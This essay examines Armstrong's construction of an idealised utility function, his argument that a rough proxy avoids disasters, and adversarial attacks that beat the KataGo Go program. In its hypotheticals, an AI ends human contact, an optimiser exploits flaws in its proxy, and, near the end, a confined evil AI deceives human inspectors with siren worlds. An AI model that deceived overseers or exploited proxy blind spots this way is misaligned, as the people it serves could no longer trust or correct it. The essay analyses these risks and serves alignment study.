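# Approximating an Idealised Utility Function: When a Rough Proxy Still Avoids Catastrophe

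## The ideal utility function and why it can only be approximated

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe choice under risk, and AI researchers use them to describe a machine's goals. Suppose Ruth rates an evening alone at 4, a loud party at 5 and a film with a friend at 7. A machine choosing for her by these numbers would pick a coin toss between the film and the evening alone over a guaranteed party, because the coin toss averages 5.5. The absolute size of the numbers doesn't matter, since doubling them all or adding ten to each would leave every choice the same.

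Some people use "utility function" to mean what a particular human ultimately cares about, while others, as *Distinctions when discussing utility functions* points out, mean something as narrow as how much people prefer widgets. An idealised utility function is the broad kind. It describes what a person's preferences would be if somebody worked them out in full, resolving the contradictions and filling the gaps.

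No real machine could compute such a function exactly, so an AI that served Ruth would have to maximise an approximation. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, argued that even a poor approximation should keep the AI away from terrible outcomes, such as a world where it has ended all meaningful human contact because contact sometimes hurts. Judging that argument requires knowing what the AI would be approximating and what prevents a closer approximation.

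### Why define a goal by a procedure

If people give an AI human values by writing them down, which is the obvious method, they may list the wrong ones. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, gives the example of the Ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. A modern list might look no better in a thousand years. It could also be too short. June Ku, a programmer with a background in academic philosophy, notes in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* that human values have a great deal of hidden complexity, and that missing one dimension can lead to very undesirable results.

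Some researchers therefore describe a way of arriving at the values rather than the values themselves, an approach called indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of a goal that refers to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. People often do something similar for one another. In Arbital's example, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so you bring the lemonade because your friend would want it if they knew what you know.

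The ideal utility function is easy to state but very hard to evaluate. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares it to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). This definition picks out exactly one number but is little help in finding it.

### Armstrong's construction

Armstrong uses U_H to denote the utility function that a full, exact synthesis of person H's preferences would produce. It is ideal only in the sense of being complete. The synthesis removes preferences that rest on factual mistakes, but if H is selfish, U_H is selfish too.

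In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong recalled a paper he had co-written which proves that behaviour alone cannot determine both what a person wants and how rationally she pursues it. For example, if Ruth stays in every Friday, she may love solitude and plan her weeks well, or she may long for company and be too shy to ring anyone. At the extreme, an agent that always picks the best option by some function R acts exactly like one that always picks the worst option by −R. More observation does not help, because both explanations fit everything the agent does.

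Armstrong's solution is to locate preferences in the small mental models people use to think about their situation and label one state better than another. He is open that this is an assumption he chooses to make. The basic unit is the partial preference, a preference inside a person's mental model that compares situations along one feature, other things being equal. In an example adapted from one he gave the Future of Life Institute, Ruth is going to a film and would prefer to invite someone she likes. Her model contains almost nothing besides the film, herself, and the friend's presence or absence.

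An early formal version, in Armstrong's post *Partial preferences and models*, splits the description of a world into foreground variables Y and background variables Z. Ruth compares two foreground values, y+ (the friend comes) and y− (she goes alone), and judges y+ with z to be better than y− with z for every background z in a normal range. Armstrong's example is the choice between walking and running home, where Sweden's GDP is a background variable that doesn't affect the choice unless it has suddenly fallen to zero. He later replaced this version because two foreground values cannot express a simple preference like "the more people smile, the better", his example in *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*. The replacement is a preorder, a ranking that can cover many states and may leave some pairs uncompared. It is more general but, by his account, a less intuitive picture of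 how people think.

Ruth has few of her preferences in mind at any moment. Armstrong uses short hypotheticals to reach the rest. *One-step hypothetical preferences* defines these as brief interventions, such as a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background, that would cause a person to call up a mental model and make a judgement within it. She need not answer aloud. Each intervention must be the first in its period, perhaps a week, so that her reaction is close to unvarnished and the AI has little chance to shape the values it is measuring. The questions may be novel ("would you move to a city where you knew nobody, for twice the pay?"), but they must not change how she thinks. If a question sets off a long chain of reasoning, Armstrong counts the result as many partial preferences. His example in *Simple and composite partial preferences* is whether to sacrifice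 one human life for a valuable relic, which depends on smaller judgements about art, crowds and the worth of a life.

The answers will vary with when and how the question is asked. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines repeatedly asking someone, at different times and in different words, what they would pay for a small violin. The prices scatter around a mean of about 5.5, but some of the variation is systematic. The person values the violin differently in the morning, at midday and in the evening, and differently again when the question describes it, accurately, as handmade. One could take the mean, give the scarcer evening answers extra weight, or decide that the evening self is the truer one. Ruth's wish for company would vary in the same way, strong on a dark Sunday and faint after a day of meetings. The procedure uses such answers to give each partial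 preference a weight, which represents its intensity relative to the others.

The procedure then generalises by grouping similar partial preferences and extending each group until it compares all possible worlds, though still only on its own narrow point. Ruth's thought about the cinema joins her thoughts about Sunday lunches and empty flats to form a general preference for company, which applies even to worlds she has never imagined. It is unclear whether an artificial companion or a simulation of a dead friend would count as company in those worlds. Armstrong returned to this problem in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), where he remarked that when an old concept breaks down there is sometimes one real inheritor and sometimes more than one. If "company" has several inheritors, Ruth's brain may contain nothing that determines which one is right for her. The 2019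 construction addresses this partly by giving less weight to judgements about extreme situations, where familiar concepts break down.

The procedure then adds the generalised preferences together, each multiplied by its weight:

U_H(w) = a₁u₁(w) + a₂u₂(w) + … + aₙuₙ(w)

Here w is a possible world, each u gives its score on one preference, and each a is a weight. Suppose Ruth has just two preferences, company with weight 5 and quiet with weight 4, and scores run from 0 to 1. The party scores 1 for company and 0 for quiet, for a total of 5. The evening alone scores 0 for company and 1 for quiet, for a total of 4. The film with a friend scores 0.8 for company and 0.75 for quiet, for a total of 4 + 3 = 7. Adding the weighted scores puts the film first, though neither preference would do so by itself. Armstrong expects compromises to come out first like this often, because very few human preferences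 are exact opposites.

He treats preferences about one's own identity differently because they seem more fragile, and proposed combining them with a smooth minimum, a function that stays close to the lowest of its inputs. Suppose Ruth wants to be a loyal friend and also an independent person. Adding the scores favours a life that scores 10 and 0 on these preferences over one that scores 4 and 4, but taking the minimum strongly favours the second life. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences* he changed his approach again, to a general exchange rate between preferences that must respect the limits set by the person's meta-preferences.

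A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or how to combine them. The procedure also synthesises meta-preferences, and uses the result to raise or lower the weights on lower-level preferences. Ruth may wish that she needed people less. If that wish halves the weight on company, to 2.5, the party drops from 5 to 2.5 and the film from 7 to 5, while the evening alone stays at 4, so the film still scores highest. The weight on company would have to fall below 1.25, a quarter of its original value, before staying in scored highest under U_H. In Armstrong's scheme, a weakly held meta-preference need not overrule a strong ordinary preference like this. Meta-preferences can also change how preferences are combined, provided that each refers only to preferences at lower levels. Preferences that refer to themselves remain an unsolved problem.

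In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong worked through the whole procedure for a simple artificial agent, and suspected there may be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. A sympathetic reply, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, places much of the difficulty in eliciting partial preferences and in meta-reasoning. Elicitation is hard because the AI must recover the model a person was using as well as their verdict, and meta-reasoning is hard because people often endorse principles that would be disastrous if carried out. An example in the discussion below the post illustrates how much the choice of model matters. Someone who wants to be "healthy" might be content to become a cyborg, whereas someone who wants to preserve a particular state of their organs would not, although today the two wishes recommend much the same behaviour.

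Armstrong's main reason for reducing all this to a single number is stability. Someone who trades chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie and maple pie for mousse again will soon notice the circle and stop, and where she stops depends on the order of the offers. He would rather fix a utility function at the start than let preferences drift under such pressures. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that utility functions neglect the possible incommensurability of human values. Ruth's friendships and her solitude, for example, may have no exchange rate. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that utility functions can capture pretty much any form of preference, even absurdly inconsistent ones, if they take into account the order in which things happen. This is trivially true, because once an outcome includes its whole history, any conduct maximises the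 utility function that gives 1 to the history it produces and 0 to every other. The argument from stability is better, but it supports building a utility function for Ruth and leaves open whether she already had one. Armstrong would agree on this point, since he says that the synthesis constructs U_H rather than discovering it, and that other constructions might serve as well.

### Two other ideals

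Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, defined an idealised utility function in a different way. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the proposal is to make a mathematical model of a single human brain and specify an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The utility function is whatever the brain settles on. Christiano claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without caveats, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

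The proposal avoids weights and sums, but setting up the simulation still requires hard decisions. One is whether the modelled brain should get hungry, since hunger clouds judgement but may also be part of what grounds sympathy. Another is how long the simulation should run. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that each such choice could change the answer. A simulated Ruth who spends three hundred years without friends, for instance, might conclude almost anything about the value of friendship. Armstrong has a related worry about procedures that stop once a person's values endorse themselves. The values can drift arbitrarily far from the starting point before that happens, and he wants a synthesis that stays near the person it began with.

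Ku's proposal, written out as computer code, is the most formal of the three. It assumes that computing power has no limit and that the AI starts with a full, fine-grained causal model of the world, including the brains of the adults who live there. The AI looks for a decision algorithm that matches the causal structure of a brain, compresses its behaviour as well as possible and interprets it charitably. It reads beliefs and values off that algorithm. It then considers how the brain would respond to all possible inputs and combines the values of these possible continuations, giving more weight to those that better satisfy the person's own standards for deciding. A questioner under *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from Stuart* preferred Christiano's version in one respect, because it takes less of a stand on metaethics, the study of what sort of thing goodness is.

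### Three obstacles to computing the ideal

"It cannot be computed" covers several different difficulties, and they call for different remedies.

The proposal just described requires the AI to find the best compression of a brain's behaviour. This involves Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols, which Ku notes that no algorithm can compute, however long it runs or however fast the hardware. If a program could compute it, a second program could contain that program, go through all strings in order, and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a threshold chosen to be far larger than the second program's own length. But by definition, no program that short can print that string. Any successful compression does give an upper bound on the complexity, and Ku suggests using some finite approximation in place of the exact value.

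Ku says the rest of the proposal should be computable, but with a complexity that "may be super-duper exponentially exponential". For example, the proposal requires considering a brain's response to all possible inputs. Even if each input were only a row of 300 yes-or-no signals, there would be about 2 × 10^90 different rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A known method would find the answer, but it would take far too long to run. Approximating this part means using sampling, shortcuts and simpler models of the person, and better algorithms or more computing power improve the result.

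The remaining obstacle is lack of data about the person, which affects Armstrong's construction most. U_H depends on how Ruth would react to a vast number of hypothetical interventions, each the first in its period. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong accepts that nobody can test a human on them all, so the AI would have to estimate the answers. In the violin example, he puts the practical limit at one question, or maybe two, before the person's attitude to the violin changes and taints further answers. Even unlimited computation on those answers could not distinguish two people who have quite different values but answer both questions the same way.

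Other information can help fill the gaps left by missing data. An AI that had watched someone for a long time might learn that they value most things differently in the evening, or warm to certain words in a description, and could then correct a single price for the violin. With a good enough model of the person's brain, the AI could put the questions to the model instead, and missing data would become a matter of computing power. Ku assumes a complete causal model from the start, so the difficulties that remain there are computational. Armstrong says much the same of his own function. Given a perfect model of H's brain, knowledge of the universe and unlimited computing power, an AI could construct U_H directly, but only if someone had first made the definition fully rigorous, which no one has yet done.

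### The proxy

V_H is the approximation of U_H that a real AI could compute and maximise. Ruth's V_H might draw on her messages, a few hundred of her evenings, what psychologists know about loneliness, and the habits of people like her. How to make an AI aim at U_H by using V_H is a separate question.

Armstrong expects U_H and V_H to differ in many formal senses. U_H combines millions of partial preferences through layers of meta-preferences, and nobody has observed these partial preferences because they are answers to questions nobody has asked. The AI can make errors at each step. It may misjudge how much Ruth values company, or define company too narrowly, so that a daily phone call counts for nothing. It may also miss her wish to need people less, and a mistake about a meta-preference changes the weight of every preference it governs. V_H could then assign most worlds the wrong utility,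 even after rescaling, and put a great many pairs of worlds in the wrong order. Armstrong writes the distance between the two functions as d(U_H, V_H), without specifying how to measure it. He calls a large difference likely rather than certain, because nobody knows how good AI systems might become at modelling people and working out what they would have said.

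## The argument that a rough approximation rules out the worst outcomes

Armstrong accepts that d(U_H, V_H) may be large, so the AI could be maximising a badly distorted copy of Ruth's preferences. He argues that V_H is still likely to be an excellent approximation in one respect, because it will steer the AI away from terrible outcomes. His argument is only a few short paragraphs long and contains two apparent slips. He calls the ideal function "U_V" once, and elsewhere he describes V_H as an approximation of V_H. He must mean U_H in both places.

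### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. U_H ranks disasters low.
2. People can recognise any such disaster as a failure, because they can see that it clashes with a proper synthesis of the person's preferences.
3. A very intelligent AI recognises whatever people recognise.
4. The AI's proxy, V_H, reflects that recognition and so ranks these disasters low as well.
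5. Therefore, if the AI maximises V_H, the result is a world that U_H ranks highly.

Armstrong's example is an AI that ends all meaningful human contact because contact sometimes causes pain, which people prefer to avoid. Ruth does hate being snubbed at parties, and that preference has a positive weight in U_H. The AI's mistake is to act on her dislike of pain as if she had no other preferences.

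Premise 1 holds here because she has many other preferences. A world of total isolation scores 0 on her general preference for company. It also prevents her from being a loyal friend, which is part of who she wants to be.

Nearly anyone could see that this outcome is a failure, as premise 2 requires. Ruth's sister can tell that Ruth would hate never speaking to anyone again without knowing whether the weight on company is 5 or 3.7. Armstrong makes the claim only about most people's preferences, which allows for the few who would be content never to speak to anyone.

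Premise 3 also seems to hold in this case. An AI that could end human contact everywhere would have to predict people well enough to overcome their resistance, and it could hardly do so without learning that they would resist. Armstrong gives a more general argument, that what is clear to people must be even clearer to a very intelligent AI.

From there he concludes directly that the AI will avoid the outcome. Premise 4 supplies the missing step. Knowing that people dread isolation changes what the AI does only if V_H includes that knowledge, which it might not if the synthesis runs separately from the rest of the AI. If V_H does include it, V_H gives the lonely world a low score and the AI chooses another. This holds even if V_H is wrong about many other things, such as how much Ruth likes parties or what she would pay for a quiet street.

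The argument covers only failures that people would clearly recognise. Suppose the AI gave everyone an artificial companion so good that they gradually stopped seeing one another. Some people would call this a more comfortable form of the loneliness disaster, and others would call it progress. Premise 2 does not settle who is right, so the argument does not show that V_H would rank this world where U_H does.

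### How much the conclusion claims

Premises 1 to 4 show only that the AI will avoid recognisable disasters. The conclusion adds that U_H will rank the resulting world highly. This follows if the world is compared with every possible arrangement of matter, since most of these contain no people and a world where people lead tolerable lives ranks near the top. It may still rank far below the best world the AI could have brought about. Armstrong needs only the first comparison, because he is aiming for an adequate outcome rather than the best one.

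An example Armstrong gave the Future of Life Institute complicates even that claim. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, while average utilitarians want the highest wellbeing per person. Suppose someone's U_H gives each view half the weight, while V_H splits them 45 to 55. A powerful AI would optimise either function so strongly that the two would lead to very different worlds. Armstrong accepts that the best world according to one function would be very bad according to the other. This doesn't worry him, because people who feel torn between the two views are rarely torn in exact proportions, and a 45/55 split should not produce a disaster if a 50/50 split doesn't. He adds that neither mixture would be acceptable on its own, since both omit most of what people care about, but he expects the same tolerance for small errors once the synthesis includes everything. He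 judges outcomes informally, by people's current preferences.

This is a sensible way to judge an outcome, but his conclusion uses a different measure, U_H itself. If a world can score very badly on U_H and still be fine, then U_H is more exact than the preferences it summarises. The argument would be safer if it concluded that the person would find the world acceptable and made no claim about its rank.

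Armstrong hedges the argument. He urges care with arguments of this type and says only that V_H is "likely" to avoid terrible outcomes. He supports premise 2 by saying that people should be able to understand any failure, especially as the construction of U_H is rather conservative. He supports premise 3 by saying that it is hard to see how a failure could be clear to people but not to a smart AI.

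Both claims depend on nobody having thought of a counterexample, which is weak evidence. Armstrong himself says in another context that when researchers patch a method until they can think of no further problems, the remaining problems are probably just beyond their ability to predict. He also notes that the organisers of the original Dartmouth conference, who planned to develop AI over a summer, could have claimed with some justification that their plan had no large conceptual holes. The Future of Life Institute interviewer read back Armstrong's estimates of a 10% chance that his whole research programme would work and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other approaches.

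Premise 2 requires only that people recognise a disaster once somebody describes it to them, which is less demanding than predicting every failure in advance. Armstrong considered the hardest case in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, a post from January 2019. He thinks a hellworld, meaning a world of very low value by human standards, could be bad in a way too complex for anyone to describe to us. But a trustworthy AI could still summarise the problem by saying which human value the world violates and how the AI arrived at that value. Because human values come from humans, Armstrong finds it almost impossible by definition that something could violate them in a way nobody could ever summarise to a human.

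A commenter suggested a world that looks like ours, except that animals and people who cannot speak suffer infinitely more than any living thing has suffered on Earth. Armstrong replied that the commenter had just described such a world. That is true, but the other people in that world would not know they lived in it. They would need a trustworthy AI to tell them, and Armstrong is very sceptical about getting one.

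### Why the ideal needs a definition

Armstrong argues that U_H is needed even if common sense is enough to rule out universal loneliness, because without it there would be nothing to approximate and so no way to say how good an approximation was. Researchers could skip the elaborate construction and have the AI learn from what people say and do, but they could then only compare one method's answers with another's. Defining U_H lets them at least ask how far V_H is from it.

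In *Why we need a theory of human values*, Armstrong compares methods of measuring human values to weather instruments. In a town that has only bright sunny days and snowstorms, pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature are so closely correlated that any one of them can measure the weather. If the town starts to get rainstorms, the correlation can break down. Similarly, what people say, choose and regret roughly agree in daily life. A powerful AI could take people far outside daily life, and they would want it to, since even a world without absolute poverty is extreme compared with the situations in which the methods agreed. If what a person says then conflicts with what they regret, there is no way to choose between the two unless somebody has defined what both were supposed to measure.

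The methods can also fail in ordinary situations. In 1919, some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose baseball games, so anyone who assumed that players want to win would have misread what they did. People may not answer honestly in a courtroom, and they pay to feel frightened at the cinema. Most of us can recognise such exceptions, but nobody has written a formal rule for doing so, and we don't all agree on the cases. Armstrong notes that some economists deny that mental illness exists. A list of known exceptions would not help an AI that met a new one. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that it is much easier to generalise from a theory of errors than from a list of them. For example, if the AI understood that a witness's testimony is unreliable because her words do not match her own mental model, it could look for the same mismatch elsewhere.

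A commenter on *why we need a theory of human values* objected that a version of Christiano's proposal could have a group of simulated humans work out what human values are, and that no other method seemed likely to do better. Armstrong replied that the simulated humans might become twisted, or that social pressures among them might become harmful. He argued that because people can already describe these failures from outside the procedure, its output cannot define human values. The commenter answered that the simulated humans could anticipate the same failures and guard against them. Armstrong did not trust them to notice the failures before they had altered themselves.

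His test is demanding, and it also applies to U_H. If people can describe from outside how U_H might turn out badly, then U_H doesn't define human values either, so premise 1 isn't true by definition and depends on how the procedure works.

### Safeguards in the construction

The main safeguard is that the synthesis uses all of a person's preferences, including very general ones. Armstrong imagines bad extrapolation combining preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth into a preference for killing everyone. A strong preference against killing everyone would push the synthesis away from that result.

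Suppose the procedure has extended two of Ruth's preferences, one against pain with weight 6 and one against coercion with weight 4, so crudely that only the absence of pain and coercion counts. An empty world contains neither, so it scores 1 on both preferences, for a weighted total of 10. A pleasant populated world scores 0.7 on both, for a total of 7, which is 3 less than the empty world. Adding a preference against killing everyone, on which the populated world scores 1 and the empty world 0, reverses the ranking if that preference has a weight of more than 3.

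A weighted sum gives no preference a veto, so the preference against killing everyone has to outweigh the errors in the others. Each additional error that favours an empty world increases the weight this preference needs. Unrelated errors would partly cancel out, but errors with a common cause, such as treating the absence of people as the absence of problems, would add up.

Another safeguard is to give less weight to judgements about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or a world where plants are conscious. Data about these situations are so sparse that the assumptions built into the AI's model largely determine the answer. Armstrong also suggests giving ambiguous extreme situations a slightly negative score, which other considerations could outweigh. This tilts U_H towards worlds that people understand, which makes premise 2 easier to believe.

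However, this discount could weaken the main safeguard, because the death of everyone and lifelong isolation are extreme situations too. It applies even when the person is completely certain, as most people are that they don't want everyone killed. The effect depends on where the AI finds the preference. If the AI relies on Ruth's answer to a question about the end of humanity, the discount applies. If it starts from her wish that her friends and neighbours stay alive, which is an ordinary preference with plenty of evidence behind it, the preference should keep most of its weight.

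Finally, people could check U_H before an AI acts on it. They could write down a small set of criteria and test U_H against them, or have an AI do so during the synthesis. One criterion might be that no world without human contact ranks above the present one. Armstrong also mentions a Last Judge, a final inspection that can lead to the result being rejected, as a sensible precaution when an error would do more harm than perfection would do good. He would also run the synthesis in complicated toy environments to see whether it behaves as people expect, and thinks these trials might suggest further criteria.

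### What the safeguards leave out

Armstrong thinks that even a true synthesis of Ruth's preferences, U_H, can be a disaster by her own standards, because some concerns do not fit the format of a partial preference and so can be left out. His example is the fear of a siren world, which looks irresistibly attractive but conceals terrible features. Someone with this fear is worried about how she might come to approve of a world, whatever its features turn out to be. Armstrong thinks one could clumsily rewrite the fear as a meta-preference, but that this might lose the point of it, especially while people only partly understand the danger.

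Another of Armstrong's examples concerns how closely U_H should follow the details of a person's preferences. One argument is that the incoherence of human preferences does people little harm. If this is sound, following every detail is less dangerous than it seems. A fixed weight cannot express this, because the consideration should count only if the argument holds, and the synthesis has no good way of testing that. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that his system cannot quite capture many judgements about what would be a disaster, and that they need more work.

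U_H might therefore fail to rank some disasters low, and premise 1 would be false for those disasters. The final check would have to catch them, and it would depend on the judgement of whoever carried it out. Armstrong warns designers not to confuse their own views about the synthesis with those of the person whose function they are building, but he admits that they may have to override that person's views, since most people have not thought deeply about how to synthesise preferences.

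U_H inherits a person's cruelty as well as their selfishness. If a man wants his neighbour to suffer, and has no false beliefs about the neighbour, his U_H keeps that preference. If he would enjoy seeing the neighbour cut off from everyone, his U_H may give that outcome a high score. Premise 1 is therefore reliable only for outcomes that are disasters by the person's own standards.

Armstrong has suggested removing anti-altruistic preferences, which are preferences for others to be harmed, before combining many people's utility functions into one for humanity. He doesn't include this step in the construction of U_H, and he finds it hard to say where to draw the line. He told the Future of Life Institute that wanting a chess opponent to lose to your brilliant strategy seems fine, while wanting someone to be lowered slowly into boiling acid does not. But much of the ordinary pleasure of winning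 depends on somebody else losing.

He could have tried to reduce the cruelty by defining U_H as what people would want after repeatedly improving themselves. He thinks this has its own dangers, and gives the example of a version of himself who wants to become more compassionate. Each improved self extends its compassion further than the last, until one values insects as much as humans and the next values rocks as much as humans. That last self then removes the humans because they can damage mountains. In his view, tying each later self to what the first one meant by compassion would prevent this.

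The 2026 post *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* is more optimistic about idealising cruel people. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, which the post describes as what someone would want if they could learn any fact, make themselves wiser and stop worrying about keeping power. The post argues that even a dictator would probably then create a world full of flourishing people, because he wishes his friends well and much of his cruelty serves to keep him in office. He might torture his existing enemies for ever, but this would outweigh the good only if he also created vast numbers of new victims, which the post considers unlikely. Commenters replied that many people enjoy dominating others for its own sake, and that a zealot's wish to see the wicked suffer might outlast his belief in God. One commenter thought that Putin getting a powerful AI would be worse than extinction.

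The post offers only limited reassurance about U_H. Its point about power may carry over, since a ruler who jails his rivals only to protect his position has no reason to jail them once an AI has made him secure. But the post also relies on what people would want after a great deal of reflection, whereas U_H is a synthesis of what they want now. A cruel wish that a person would give up after such reflection keeps its weight in U_H unless the person already has a meta-preference strong enough to reduce it.

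## Whether people and capable AI systems recognise the same failures

Armstrong's argument assumes that people can recognise any disaster as a failure, and that a very intelligent AI recognises whatever people recognise. Either premise could be false while the other is true. An AI might overlook something that any passer-by would notice, or people might approve of a terrible world.

### Common judgements and rare ones

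The claim about AI is easy to believe for the loneliness example. People have written about loneliness for thousands of years, and language models learn from a large share of what people have written. An AI trained on this text would need a very odd gap in its knowledge to predict that Ruth would enjoy never speaking to anyone again.

Armstrong's claim is much wider, because it covers every failure that people would recognise, including failures nobody has written about. Tests on ordinary moral questions can't establish this claim, however well an AI does on them. Suppose an AI misjudges one situation in a million. A test of a thousand situations chosen at random would have about a 0.1% chance of including any that it misjudges. But if the AI compares a billion possible plans, it would misjudge about a thousand of them, and if it overrates those plans, it may well choose one.

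The board game Go provides a well-studied example of such a gap. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines how the game might continue. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

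Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The program could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see its weights. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. As it improved, the researchers gave it stronger versions of KataGo to play.

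Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games.

They trained another attacker against the version with the new rule, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround that group with a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones, but for most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

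The attacker is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the ring strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without a computer's help. The researcher even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat anyone.

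These games are a counterexample to Armstrong's general rule that what is clear to people must be even clearer to a very capable AI. They also show how long a blind spot can go unnoticed. KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it to play and analyse games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did.

### Attempts to remove the blind spot

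In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of its 50 games against a later network using 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even when the network used 4,096 visits per move.

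Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The simplest was further training on known attack positions. They also ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then the attacker against the latest KataGo. Finally, they trained a Go program from scratch using a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. New attackers beat all three defences.

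| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further such training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | Last attacker in the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | New attacker, long ring | 512 | 81% |
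| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | New attacker, long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer program | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. For example, the new attacker's win rate after the arms race falls from 81% to 4% when KataGo searches more. But Tseng and colleagues also wanted a program that no opponent could lead into a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. None of the defended programs met this standard, which is close to Armstrong's premise about AI, restricted to one game.

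Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, differing in its size, its position and the stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but what the programs learned about one did not carry over smoothly to the next. During the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them once they were known.

KataGo's developer explained the problem in a comment under *Beyond the board*, a post about these experiments. Large groups of stones can fight in an enormous number of ways. KataGo encounters many ordinary fights in self-play, but rings are so rare that it never learns to handle them well, and what it learns from other fights doesn't transfer.

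The "gift" attack has a related cause. It exploits the superko rule, which forbids a move that would repeat an earlier position. KataGo gives away two stones, predicting that it will capture one back, but the rule blocks the recapture. The network receives information about this rule, yet its predictions stayed the same when the developer changed the version of the rule in these positions. The version makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and the shape involved is usually harmless. The developer's best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as harmless everywhere.

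An AI that learned human values from examples could make the same kind of mistake. Nearly everything Ruth has said about company was about human company, so her statements may contain almost no evidence about whether it mattered to her that the company was human, just as KataGo's games contained almost no evidence about superko.

KataGo remains far stronger than people in normal play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes a July 2026 match in which Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 after studying it for months. He had a two-stone advantage in each game, though some analysts had thought he might need six. Shin said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. KataGo's latest major release supports transformers, which its developers describe as much stronger for the same amount of computation. Added strength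 alone is unlikely to remove the weakness to rings, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained had it too.

### What Go can show about values

KataGo's blind spot shows that an AI can be more capable than people and still fail to recognise something they recognise. A badly chosen goal doesn't explain the blind spot, because KataGo's training rewarded it for winning, and losing a large ring usually loses the game. A general lack of ability doesn't explain it either, because KataGo was superhuman by a wide margin.

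The Go results don't show that AI systems will have similar blind spots about values. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo never learned from human games, so it had no particular reason to find the same things obvious as people do, whereas a language model learns from human descriptions. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily tell a novice how to defend against the ring. Nobody can explain this to KataGo, but an AI that understood language could use the same advice.

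In other ways, values are harder than Go. A game of Go ends with a score, so KataGo's mistake becomes plain as soon as it loses the ring. If an AI wrongly decided that Ruth didn't care whether her friends were human, there would be no score to reveal the mistake. She might complain, but the AI would interpret the complaint using the same faulty model of what she wants, and might conclude that she needed a better artificial friend.

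The Go programs failed often only because somebody went looking for their weaknesses. An AI that maximises V_H could find the blind spots in its own understanding of values even if nobody set out to look for them, because it searches for whatever V_H ranks highest, and this can include worlds that V_H badly overrates.

Armstrong's premise is believable for failures, such as universal loneliness, that people have described or that closely resemble ones they have described. Training KataGo against known attacks has also taken little effort, which suggests that designers could address any particular disaster they thought of. The premise is much weaker for failures that people would recognise immediately but have never mentioned.

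### Worlds that pass inspection

Even if an AI recognised everything that people recognise, people might not recognise every disaster. Armstrong himself raised one of the main difficulties through the thought experiment about siren worlds, which is the basis for his worry that U_H could leave out some concerns.

He imagines an evil AI that people have confined so tightly that it can only propose future worlds. People inspect each proposal, and if they approve of one, it comes about exactly as proposed. The AI can do harm only through what it proposes, so it proposes a siren world.

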